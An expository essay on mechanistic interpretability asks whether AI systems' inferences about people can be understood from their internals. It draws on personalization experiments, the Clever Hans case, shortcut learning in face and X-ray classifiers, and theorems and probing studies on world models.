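# Can an AI system's ability to sense its surroundings and predict people be understood from its internal operation?

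## What would it mean to understand, from the inside, how a machine senses and predicts people?

Many AI systems infer unstated things about people and predict what those people will do next. A chatbot suggests different films to a user who mentions playground games than to one who doesn't. Software in a car estimates whether the person at the kerb is about to step into the road. These systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions that learn their behaviour from examples, and no engineer wrote down the method they use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, look for that method in the numbers a network computes between input and output.

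The film case comes from an experiment in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026), which used a language model to write matched pairs of five-turn conversations. In one version, every user turn hinted at a demographic group, and in the other, neutral filler replaced the hints. Neither version gave the user's age, and both ended by asking for five films. Across 50 scenarios, hints that the user was a child shifted the recommendations of all five models tested, while hints that the user was white shifted none. For the child hints, the more a model's internal state differed from its state in the neutral version, the more the films changed, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.80 depending on the model and the measure of change. Deleting the part of the internal state associated with a hint weakened the shift in some models and barely affected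 it in others.

Yan and colleagues do not conclude that the models work out the user's age, or that researchers have found where they do it. Talk of playgrounds might lead to children's films because the topics are related, without any intermediate step that concerns the user. Something inside the models does track the behaviour, and interfering with it sometimes has an effect. Whether this amounts to understanding depends on how strictly we define the word.

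### How training produces abilities that nobody planned

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the standard way to build and train a neural network. The network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple threshold-like function. The designers choose how many units there are and how they connect, but an algorithm sets the weights. It runs the network on training examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

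A network with a single weight, w, shows how training works. The network outputs w times its input, w starts at 0.2, and the training example pairs the input 2 with the right answer 1. The output is 0.4 and the squared error is 0.36. At this point the error falls at a rate of 2.4 per unit increase in w, so with a step size of 0.1 the algorithm raises w by 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24, to 0.44. The output becomes 0.88 and the error drops to about 0.014. Large models are trained the same way, with billions of weights and vast numbers of examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

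A language model is trained mainly to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large amount of text. Age is not an explicit part of this task, but a ten-year-old and a pensioner tend to finish a sentence differently, so weights that respond to signs of age predict slightly better, and training favours them. Later training on examples of good answers shapes how the chatbot uses what it has learned.

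Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and carries that vector forward through its layers. In every layer, a component called attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms what has arrived at each position. Both add their results to the running vector. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the update for one layer as:

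new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, whereas its weights stay the same across inputs. Because components only add to the stream, its state at any layer is the starting vector plus a sum of contributions, and a researcher can inspect or delete each contribution separately. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looked for a representation of the user in the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B, whose stream holds 5,120 numbers at each token position. Yan and colleagues took their readings at the last token of the film request, where attention could have gathered information from all five turns.

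### What counts as sensing and predicting

We will say that a system senses X if some internal state varies with X because of its input, and that it predicts people if its outputs or internal states anticipate what they do next.

The bar for sensing is deliberately low. It matches the broadest notion of representation that Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, found across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. Under that notion, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. By this standard, a thermostat senses temperature. Neither sensing nor prediction, as used here, implies consciousness.

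A low bar is a problem, as Baker and colleagues explain, because a state that carries information about one thing usually carries information about several. An internal state that rises with talk of playgrounds will vary with the user's age, the topic, and whether the user has small children. Saying that the state senses age means choosing one of these, and that choice needs its own evidence.

A system may also sense something without using it. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, tested eight language models that accept speech. Most could identify a speaker's gender from the voice, but they had more trouble with age, especially with elderly speakers. When asked to answer questions in a style suited to the speaker, child or adult, most adapted little. They adapted much better when the prompt also stated the speaker's group in writing. The models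 could tailor their answers, and many could recognise the speaker's group from the voice, but they did not reliably use what they recognised to tailor their answers. So "the system uses this information" is always a claim about a particular behaviour, since information that determines the answer to "how old is the speaker?" may have no effect on the next reply.

A system can predict what people will do without anything like insight into their minds. Landry and Akhloufi (2025), in *TrajFusionNet*, built a network that takes a pedestrian's observed path and the vehicle's speed, forecasts both, and uses those forecasts to estimate whether the pedestrian will cross. Engineers call this task predicting crossing "intention", but the network meets the definition of prediction above whether or not anything in it corresponds to an intention.

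### Three meanings of "opaque"

People often call these systems black boxes, and the phrase covers at least three situations that call for different remedies.

Sometimes outsiders can't understand a system because they have no access to its internal workings. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin on a proprietary tool that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. Its owner keeps it secret, but its documentation suggests that it is not too complicated to follow. Publishing the tool would give outsiders the access they lack. Users of a commercial chatbot on a web page lack access too, since they see only the text that goes in and the text that comes out.

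Anyone can download an open neural network and print all its weights without learning how it picks films for children. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) notes that this kind of opacity affects experts as much as users. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026), the blogger James Henry distinguishes being unable to look inside a system from not yet fully understanding what one sees there. Biologists, for example, have had the complete wiring diagram of a 302-neuron worm since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

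Stein and Raidl distinguish opacity about what a trained network has encoded from opacity about how training produced it. They suspect that some of the second kind is irreducible, because small changes in the starting weights can grow into large differences later. But the weights are fixed once training ends, so one can study what the network computes without being able to reconstruct its history, just as one can work out how a lock operates without knowing how it was made. An account of that history would probably still help, as Stein and Raidl expect.

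In the remaining case, researchers understand individual parts but not the whole, which is as far as most successful work on large models currently gets. Barez and colleagues give the example of a component that researchers identify as retrieving facts about Paris. The finding can be correct and still miss other routes by which the same facts reach the answer. Most current methods for tracing a computation also explain the choice of a single token, while a chatbot's manner towards a child develops over hundreds of tokens.

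### Behaviour and mechanism

Behavioural evidence comes from inputs and outputs alone, while mechanistic study looks for the internal steps by which an input leads to an output. The case for mechanistic study, which takes far more time and computing, is that any behavioural test covers only a finite set of inputs. Two networks can agree on all of them while computing their answers in quite different ways, and may then give different answers on the next input. Barez and colleagues also point out that behavioural tests can show that an ability is present but cannot establish that it is absent.

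*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls a sharp split between studying behaviour and studying internal operation misleading, since studying behaviour reveals what needs explaining and catalogues its details. The film experiment supports this. Yan and colleagues tried nine kinds of hint, and only by comparing outputs could they tell which ones produced a shift that an internal account would have to explain.

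### A ladder of understanding

"We understand how the network does it" can stand for claims of very different strength. Baker and colleagues distinguish information that a system merely carries from information in a usable form and information in actual use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that knowing that a component matters is different from knowing what it does. With a test on fresh cases at the top, these distinctions make a ladder of four rungs:

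1. Readout: researchers can read the information from the system's internal states.
2. Use: they have shown that the system uses the information to produce its behaviour.
3. Steps: they know the steps that compute the information and turn it into behaviour.
4. Prediction: their account of those steps predicts behaviour on new inputs.

Researchers do not always reach the rungs in this order. Neuroscientists have known for decades that one region of the frog's brain mediates its strike at prey, but they still dispute exactly what the activity there represents. Researchers can also forecast a system's outputs by fitting a statistical curve, without knowing the steps that produce those outputs, so a forecast counts as rung 4 only if it follows from the account at rung 3.

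A small invented network makes the climb easy to follow. It predicts whether a pedestrian will cross, from four inputs: distance to the kerb in metres, walking speed towards the kerb in metres per second, whether there is a crosswalk, and the person's height. Real predictors use similar cues. In one scene in *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025), where a woman walks towards a crosswalk, the network placed 80% of its attention weight on the surroundings. The invented network has three internal units, A, B and C, and training has left it with these weights, which the researchers have not yet examined:

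- A = 2 × speed − distance, or 0 if that is negative
- B = 1 if there is a crosswalk, otherwise 0
- C = height in metres
- score = A + 0.5 × B + 0 × C − 1, and a positive score means "will cross"

The researchers first record the units while many pedestrians go by. Unit A tends to be high for people who then cross, and unit C rises with height. A probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a property from activations, would recover both whether a person will cross and how tall they are. Recovering a property this way is readout, and by the definition above the network senses height.

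To test whether a network uses a unit, researchers change the unit and watch the output. For example, a child 1.2 metres tall is one metre from the kerb at a crosswalk, walking at 1.5 metres per second. A is 2, B is 1 and the score is 1.5, so the network predicts a crossing. Setting A to zero lowers the score to −0.5 and flips the prediction, while setting C to zero changes nothing. The network therefore carries the child's height in C but doesn't use it. Behavioural testing could not have revealed this, because a unit that has no effect on the output can't be detected from the output.

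In real networks, deleting a part can give a misleading picture of what it does. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers delete part of a language model, later parts can partly make up for the loss, so a small effect does not prove that the deleted part was unused. Large effects can also mislead. Suddenly silencing a particular brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song.

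We also cannot tell what A computes from the flipped prediction alone, but we can read it from the weights. A computes how far into the road the person will be in two seconds at their present pace. The network predicts a crossing if that distance exceeds one metre, or half a metre where there is a crosswalk. A test case confirms that A does not register speed alone. When a child walks just as fast but is four metres from the kerb, A drops to zero and the score is −0.5, so the network does not predict a crossing. If A registered only speed, the network would still predict one.

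Once they know the steps the network follows, the researchers can predict what it will do in situations it has never met, including where it will go wrong. Someone sprinting at three metres per second towards a bus stop at the kerb, two metres away, will score 3, and the network will wrongly predict "will cross". Someone standing still at the edge of a crosswalk, about to step out, will score −0.5, and the network will make the dangerous prediction "will not cross". If the network behaves as forecast, the account of it has reached rung 4, even if the network is a poor judge of pedestrians.

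The film experiment provides a much lower level of understanding. Yan and colleagues found a signal that tracks the effect of child hints in all five models, but they measured it by comparing two matched conversations, which achieves less than reading a user's age from a single one. When they deleted the signal, they found evidence that some of the models use it. They did not set out to trace the steps that lead from a remark about playgrounds to a list of children's films.

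## How can one tell a real perception of people from a shortcut?

Researchers need to know what a system responds to before they look for how it perceives people. A network can do well on a test by using a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the right answer in the test data but isn't what people think the network perceives. Psychologists solved this problem in a Berlin courtyard long before neural networks existed, and their method still works as a template.

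### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse called Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read German and name musical notes. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins and a counting frame, much as one teaches a child. Hans gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof, and he also answered strangers when von Osten was away. That September thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and two professors, signed a statement that they had found no tricks.

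Oskar Pfungst, a young psychologist, then ran controlled tests, which he describes in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911). In the first series, Hans was shown a number card that no person present could see, and he tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that nobody could blame the failures on the horse's mood. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated the problems knowing the sums, he got 29 of 31.

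The next series used blinders to block the horse's view of the questioner. With large blinders, Hans was right in 6% of the trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner and in 89% of those in which he could. In 39 of 108 earlier trials with smaller blinders, nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as "unseen". By that count, Hans was right about half the time without seeing the questioner, so he seemed not to need to see them.

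Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly, and when the taps reached the right number, his head jerked slightly upwards. Hans started tapping at the lean and stopped at the jerk. But the jerk might have been a reaction to the horse stopping, so two observers with stopwatches timed the man and the horse separately. With Pfungst as questioner, the jerk came first in almost every trial. The timings for von Osten were less clear because his movements were smaller.

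Pfungst then produced the cue on purpose. He asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. Hans also began tapping, without being asked, whenever Pfungst stooped to write a note. Later, in the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's role. Twenty-five people thought of numbers while he tapped with his hand and watched their heads. All but two made the same kind of movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and hardly any of them noticed that they were moving.

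Hans could not count, but he could read involuntary movements in people that a professional animal trainer had looked for and missed. This was a real ability to perceive people, though not the ability von Osten claimed. The thirteen signatories had asked whether anyone was cheating and correctly concluded that nobody was, but much of the public took their finding to mean that the horse could think.

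Von Osten had also tested his own belief, which was that Hans could hear him silently pronounce the question, by blocking the supposed sound. Hans failed 95% of the blocked trials and passed all of the unblocked ones. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans often answered correctly with the sound "blocked", and did just as well when Pfungst had not even thought the question. Pfungst concluded that von Osten, who knew which result he expected on each trial, had been fooling himself.

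### Faces on dating sites

Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans...*, claimed that software could tell people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and this claim can be examined in the same way. They took 35,326 photographs of white Americans from a dating site, ran them through a network built for recognising faces, and trained a simple classifier on its output. They scored the classifier by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. An AUC of 0.81 means that, given photographs of one gay and one straight person, the classifier rates the gay person as more likely to be gay 81% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5. From one photograph per person, the classifier scored 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women, while human judges scored 0.61 and 0.54.

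Wang and Kosinski thought that the classifier was picking up face shape, which they linked to hormone levels before birth. They pointed out that the outline of the face alone gave 0.75 for men, and an outline is hard to change by grooming.

Two Google researchers, Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, and the psychologist Todorov replied in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They surveyed 8,000 Americans with 77 yes/no questions. Straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians did. Gay men wore glasses more often than straight men, and young gay men were less likely than young straight men to have a beard. They then tested a deliberately crude rule for telling a lesbian from a straight woman: guess that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and toss a coin if both or neither do. This rule was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about things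 like hair length, lipstick and outdoor work, raised that to 70%, compared with the network's 71%. Guesses based on height, which people don't choose, were right only 51% of the time.

They also answered the point about face shape by arguing that straight men tend to photograph themselves from below. A low camera makes the chin look bigger and the nose shorter. The straight men's nostrils are more visible in the averaged faces, which fits this explanation, but nobody had measured the camera angles.

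The survey shows that presentation is enough to reach the women's score, but not that the network used it, because the respondents were not the people in the photographs. To find out what a classifier uses, one has to change its inputs and see whether its predictions change.

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) tested cues that critics had named, using 20,910 new photographs from dating sites in many countries. A classifier of the same design scored 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women. When Leuner matched the groups so that half of the gay men and half of the straight men had facial hair, the men's score fell only to 0.67. Matching for glasses gave about the same result. The angle of the head was only weakly related to orientation, with correlations of 0.16 at most, although Leuner tested each angle separately and a combination might do better. These results count against the idea that the classifier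 relied on those cues.

Another of Leuner's tests counts against face shape as the explanation. Leuner shrank each picture to a grid of five by five pixels, leaving a few smudges of colour, and trained a new classifier on the grids. It scored 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, level with a classifier given the positions of the facial features. The outline of the face was among the least useful parts this time, and the eyes were the most useful.

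Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, masked photographs of faces until only a thin border of background was left. The border still predicted orientation better than chance, as did three numbers giving the overall brightness of each colour. Gay men had uploaded brighter pictures than straight men. The border doesn't show the face, so at least part of the signal lies in how people take and choose their photographs. It might come from lighting, the phone, or the way a particular site compresses images.

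The original data is also disputed. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman passed on an anonymous reanalysis that reshuffled the published dataset and got AUCs below 0.57. Gelman had not checked it, and the published files contain noise and reordered variables to protect the people in them. The general finding doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, since Leuner obtained it from different photographs.

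The finding doesn't establish how useful the classifier would be outside the test, which uses equal numbers of gay and straight people. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) objected in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* that "gaydar" studies remove the social context in which people read one another. That context includes the proportion of people who are gay. If 60 people in a crowd of 1,000 are gay and a classifier is right about 80% of each group, it will correctly flag 48 people and wrongly flag 188, so about four out of five of those it flags will be straight.

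We can be fairly confident that dating photographs carry information about sexual orientation and that much of it comes from how people present themselves. We don't yet know whether facial structure adds anything. Photographing everyone in the same light, at the same angle and with the same expression would test this much better than any amount of filtering pictures that people took of themselves.

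### Retinas and X-rays

Medical images come closer to that ideal, because patients don't choose the lighting and rarely try to change how their retina looks. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted age to within about three and a quarter years on average. They also predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, although specialists had not thought that such photographs showed it.

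In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three collections of chest X-rays, about 680,000 images in all. Radiologists generally believe this is impossible. For Black patients, AUCs ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 on held-out images from the same collection and from 0.96 to 0.98 on the other collections, where a cue peculiar to one hospital would not have worked.

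Gichoya and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations one at a time. If the network was detecting body weight, body-mass index alone should predict race well, but it gave an AUC of 0.55. Diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density left the network's AUC at about 0.95. However, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they trained a network on data in which every group had the same mix of diseases. That drop might mean that disease matters more than the other tests suggest, or it might come from the smaller set of images that usually remains after matching.

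They also damaged the images. After a filter removed coarse structure and kept only fine texture, the radiologists on the team could not recognise the images as X-rays, yet networks trained on them still did well. Performance stayed above chance down to a resolution of four by four pixels. In most cases, networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. However, ordinary blurring lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, and noise lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.80.

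After these tests, Gichoya and colleagues still could not identify what the networks were detecting. They concluded that it was not a proxy such as weight or disease. That goes slightly further than the tests support, because each test excludes only a cue that someone thought of and had data for.

It is not obvious what would count as perceiving race in a medical image without a shortcut. Sex has anatomical consequences, so a network could in principle detect it directly in a retinal image. But Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social category that combines how people see themselves with how others see them. A network that predicts race from an image of a lung must therefore be responding to something correlated with that category. We can only ask what that is, and whether the correlation would hold in another hospital or country.

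### Looking for the cue

Researchers can crop and blur images to learn where information can survive, but this doesn't show which parts of the images the original network used. This is especially true when a new network is trained on the damaged images, as in many of these tests, because it may learn to use a cue that the original network didn't.

Saliency maps are supposed to fill this gap. The usual method calculates how much a small change to each pixel would alter the network's output, then colours the image accordingly. Poplin and colleagues used a related heat map, which highlighted the optic disc and the blood vessels. This narrows the search but does not show whether the vessels' width, colour or branching matters. For race in X-rays, the maps highlighted no consistent region. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that the maps did highlight, the AUC dropped but stayed at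 0.67 or above, so the rest of the image also held usable information. Some maps have a worse defect. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) scrambled networks' weights and found that certain popular methods still produced much the same maps, which means those maps mostly reflect the edges in the image.

A more informative method is to generate counterfactual images, which show how a picture would look with one thing changed. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang and colleagues (2024) used a classifier to guide the training of an image generator. Their program searched the generator for attributes that changed the classifier's output, then redrew real pictures with one of these attributes increased or decreased. A panel of experts from several fields compared the original and altered pictures and suggested what had changed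 and why it might matter.

Some of the attributes were medically sensible, such as an enlarged heart. Others were Clever Hans shortcuts. A classifier that estimated whether people had low haemoglobin from photographs of their eyes responded to eye makeup, presumably because women wear more of it and also have lower haemoglobin on average. In retinal photographs, the method found visible differences between the sexes that researchers had not known about. These differences come closest to answering the puzzle that Poplin and colleagues left, but they are still hypotheses, because the generator may change several things at once and experts have to name what they see.

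Pfungst's last step was to produce the cue himself, and Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, did something similar with ultrasound videos of the heart. On videos from a hospital not used in training, their networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85, but race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71. They then built training sets in which sex and race were correlated to a chosen degree. At a setting of 80%, for example, 80% of the white patients were men and 80% of the others were women. With the sexes balanced, the AUC for race was 0.57. It rose to about 0.85 as the imbalance approached 100%, because a network could then score well on race by recognising sex. Tying race to sex in the training data made almost no difference to networks that predicted sex.

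This shows how a shortcut can create an apparent ability, but it does not explain the X-ray results, where the scores are far higher than age and sex could produce. The way hospitals make the images may partly explain those scores. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest X-rays*, found that the technical settings used to take and process X-rays affected what networks predicted about race in two of the same collections. Gichoya and colleagues had assumed that these settings did not depend on the patient.

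Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn race or ethnicity from the values of vital signs, without any image. Gichoya and colleagues had reached an AUC of 0.81 when predicting race from mammograms, and a network in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reached 0.95. The same researchers also retrained networks that had learned to measure breast density so that they predicted race. These reached about 0.8, whether or not their original training had included patients of different races. So a network can pick up features useful for predicting race while learning an unrelated task, even from data in which race doesn't vary.

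Engineers can sometimes weaken a shortcut without identifying it. *Drop the shortcuts* describes a scheme that alters chest X-rays and brain scans, in both training and testing, to disguise demographic information while the network looks for disease. This is useful to a hospital, but none of this work identifies the visual features that let an X-ray classifier score 0.97.

### Traits inferred from text

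Language models infer personal traits from what people write, and a human reader can at least see the cues. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave models comments by real users of the discussion site Reddit and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. GPT-4, then the strongest model, was right on its first guess 85% of the time and within three guesses 95% of the time. In one example, a writer complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the model names the city. Software that removes names and places doesn't catch a remark like this.

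The 85% score belongs to GPT-4, which is long out of date, and today's models are much more capable. But a higher score would not settle what the models perceive. Human readers supplied the "right" answers in this study by studying the same users' comments, so the score measures agreement with careful readers. If the readers and the model share a stereotype, they can both be wrong about the writer, and the model's answer will still count as correct.

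It is also harder to say what counts as a shortcut in text. The phrase "hook turn" is good evidence that a writer lives in Melbourne, and a detective would use it, but a tourist could write it too. One way to test whether a model's answer depends on the writer or the topic is to vary one while keeping the other fixed. The film experiment by Yan and colleagues also didn't separate the person from the topic. Even if a chatbot correctly answers "where does this writer live?", that doesn't show that it works this out unasked in ordinary conversation. To find out, researchers have to look at its internal representation of the user.

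### Controls, and what they leave open

The cases above suggest a few checks for any claim that a system perceives something about people. These checks test only behaviour, so a system that passes them all may still reach its answers by unknown steps.

- Hide the answer from everyone who takes part in the test, as Pfungst did with the number cards. If performance collapses, the answer was leaking from somewhere, but the collapse does not show where.
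- Take away one source of information at a time, by blinders, cropping or blurring. If performance survives, the cue may still have been in use, because the system can fall back on another one.
- Match the groups on every known cue, such as glasses, age or disease. Matching does nothing about a cue that nobody has recorded.
- Test on people from another place, photographed or scanned with other equipment. A shortcut that exists in both places will pass.
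- Produce the suspected cue deliberately and leave everything else alone. If the answer follows the cue, the system responds to it, though perhaps to other cues as well. This was the test that convinced Pfungst, and for neural networks researchers can also apply it to the activations themselves, with probes to suggest which ones to change.

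## Must a system that predicts its surroundings contain a model of them that can be recovered?

It makes sense to look inside a network for a model of people only if the network is likely to contain one. A network that predicts well may contain a world model, meaning internal states that track its surroundings and how they change. Or it may rely on many rules of thumb that each cover a narrow range of cases. Theorists have tried to prove that capable systems must contain a world model, and experimenters have looked for one in networks whose "world" is simple enough to check, such as a board game or a street map.

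### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) gave an early and influential proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator, in their sense, is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady. One of their examples is a hunter's brain, which has to adjust for the bird's angle and the wind so that the shot hits every time. The outcome depends on both the system's state and the regulator's response. An optimal regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how spread out they are and is zero when the outcome is always the same.

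Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. If a regulator sometimes gave different responses to one state, and these led to different outcomes, then shifting a little probability toward the response with the more common outcome would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator would not be optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. This leaves a fixed rule that assigns a response to each state. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system, and they inferred that a brain must form models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently.

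But a fixed rule can satisfy the theorem while being much less than a model. A valve that stays closed at every pressure keeps the level of a water tank steady, yet its rule contains no information about the pressure. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the researcher John Wentworth argues that the paper's claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables from information about them, and he calls its title and summary "the most misleading" of any maths paper he has seen. Conant and Ashby conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they called these unnecessarily complex. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adds that the proof relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

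Researchers have tried to repair the theorem. Wentworth's own version adds an information bottleneck: having to compress its observations before it acts can force the regulator to build an internal model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having a model. However, the model may be trivial, and they treat it as part of how the observer chooses to describe the system, so the result doesn't help anyone find a model inside it.

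### Extracting a model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also object that Conant and Ashby's "model" could be a constant rule. Their own theorem concerns a model that can predict what happens next. It assumes a world with a finite number of states. In each state an agent picks an action, which leads to each possible next state with some fixed probability. The agent always observes which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a sufficiently accurate estimate of these transition probabilities.

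The agent also receives a goal. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have, so δ = 0.5 means doing at least half as well as possible. If p is the true probability of some transition, the agent's choices determine an estimate p̂ with

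|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error therefore shrinks as the agent copes with longer goals or gets closer to the best possible performance.

The procedure behind this formula offers the agent a series of bets. Take an invented world with two states, in which a sticky door is either open or closed. Pulling always closes an open door. Pushing a closed door opens it with probability 0.7, which the researchers don't know. Pushing an open door or pulling a closed one does nothing. The door starts open, and the agent must make ten attempts at opening it, closing it again whenever an attempt succeeds. It can win in either of two ways:

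- push first, and then succeed on at most k of the ten attempts
- pull first, and then succeed on more than k of them

The first push or pull isn't one of the ten attempts. It only shows which bet the agent has taken. The chances of winning follow from the binomial distribution:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | pull |
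| 6 | 35% | 65% | pull |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | push |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | push |

The researchers raise k one step at a time. An optimal agent switches from pull to push at k = 7, and dividing by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. This matches the true probability only by chance, because any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. An agent with δ = 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, for which the formula allows an error of about 0.2. A thousand attempts would reduce that to 0.02. Repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers the whole world model.

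Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the average error still fell to about 0.03 for the most experienced agents. This is good evidence that the procedure tolerates imperfect agents. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the result is not evidence that agents develop models unprompted.

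### What the theorem leaves out

Richens and colleagues prove that the theorem can't be extended to agents that look only one step ahead. If the goal is just to have the closed door open at the next moment, pushing is a better choice than pulling whether it works 70% or 1% of the time. The best choice therefore shows only that the probability isn't zero.

A competent agent may also have no useful estimate of how likely a rare event is. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, a hundred attempts and δ = 0.5 give an error bound of 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself.

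The original proof also assumes that the agent observes everything and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions under further conditions. The extension requires δ to be below 0.5, because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would do at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. It covers partly observed worlds only if the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world at all. For example, if the door looked the same whether open or closed, an agent that only had to produce certain observations would not need to know the 0.7.

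Richens and colleagues recover a model from the agent's choices alone, without locating it in a network. A network's activations determine its choices, so the information must be in the network in some form, but the theorem doesn't specify the form or the place. It also doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. The betting procedure would extract 0.7 even from a gigantic table that lists the right action for every goal and situation, although no entry in the table is about how often the door opens. Recovering a model from choices alone therefore falls short even of readout, the lowest rung on the ladder of understanding.

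Many of the networks in this field only predict what comes next and don't pursue goals. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for these networks. In a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, a network that allows exactly the right next steps after every possible history has captured the rules completely. Getting the next step almost always right guarantees far less. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where a move is legal unless its column is full. A program that ignores the game and picks columns at random would name a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

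### A board inside a network

So one has to look inside the system, and the best-known case is a network that plays Othello. In this game, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs that they trap, so the legal moves depend on the whole position. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a transformer trained to continue lists of moves, given only the names of squares and never the board itself. Yet a probe could read the state of the board from the network's activations with high accuracy. When the researchers edited the activations to match a different board, the predicted moves changed accordingly, which showed that the network used its record of the position.

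Their probe worked only if it was non-linear, meaning that it did more than add up weighted activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the earlier probes were trained to detect black and white discs. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of whoever moves next. A linear probe trained to detect these categories reads the board well. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe could read the board even in a network with a single layer.

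How much of the board an Othello network represents depends on its training. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks from the original Othello study by checking whether each predicted the same set of continuations after different openings that reach the same position. The network trained on artificial games did well. The one trained on championship games mostly failed, and it broke down immediately when they forced it to play unusual moves.

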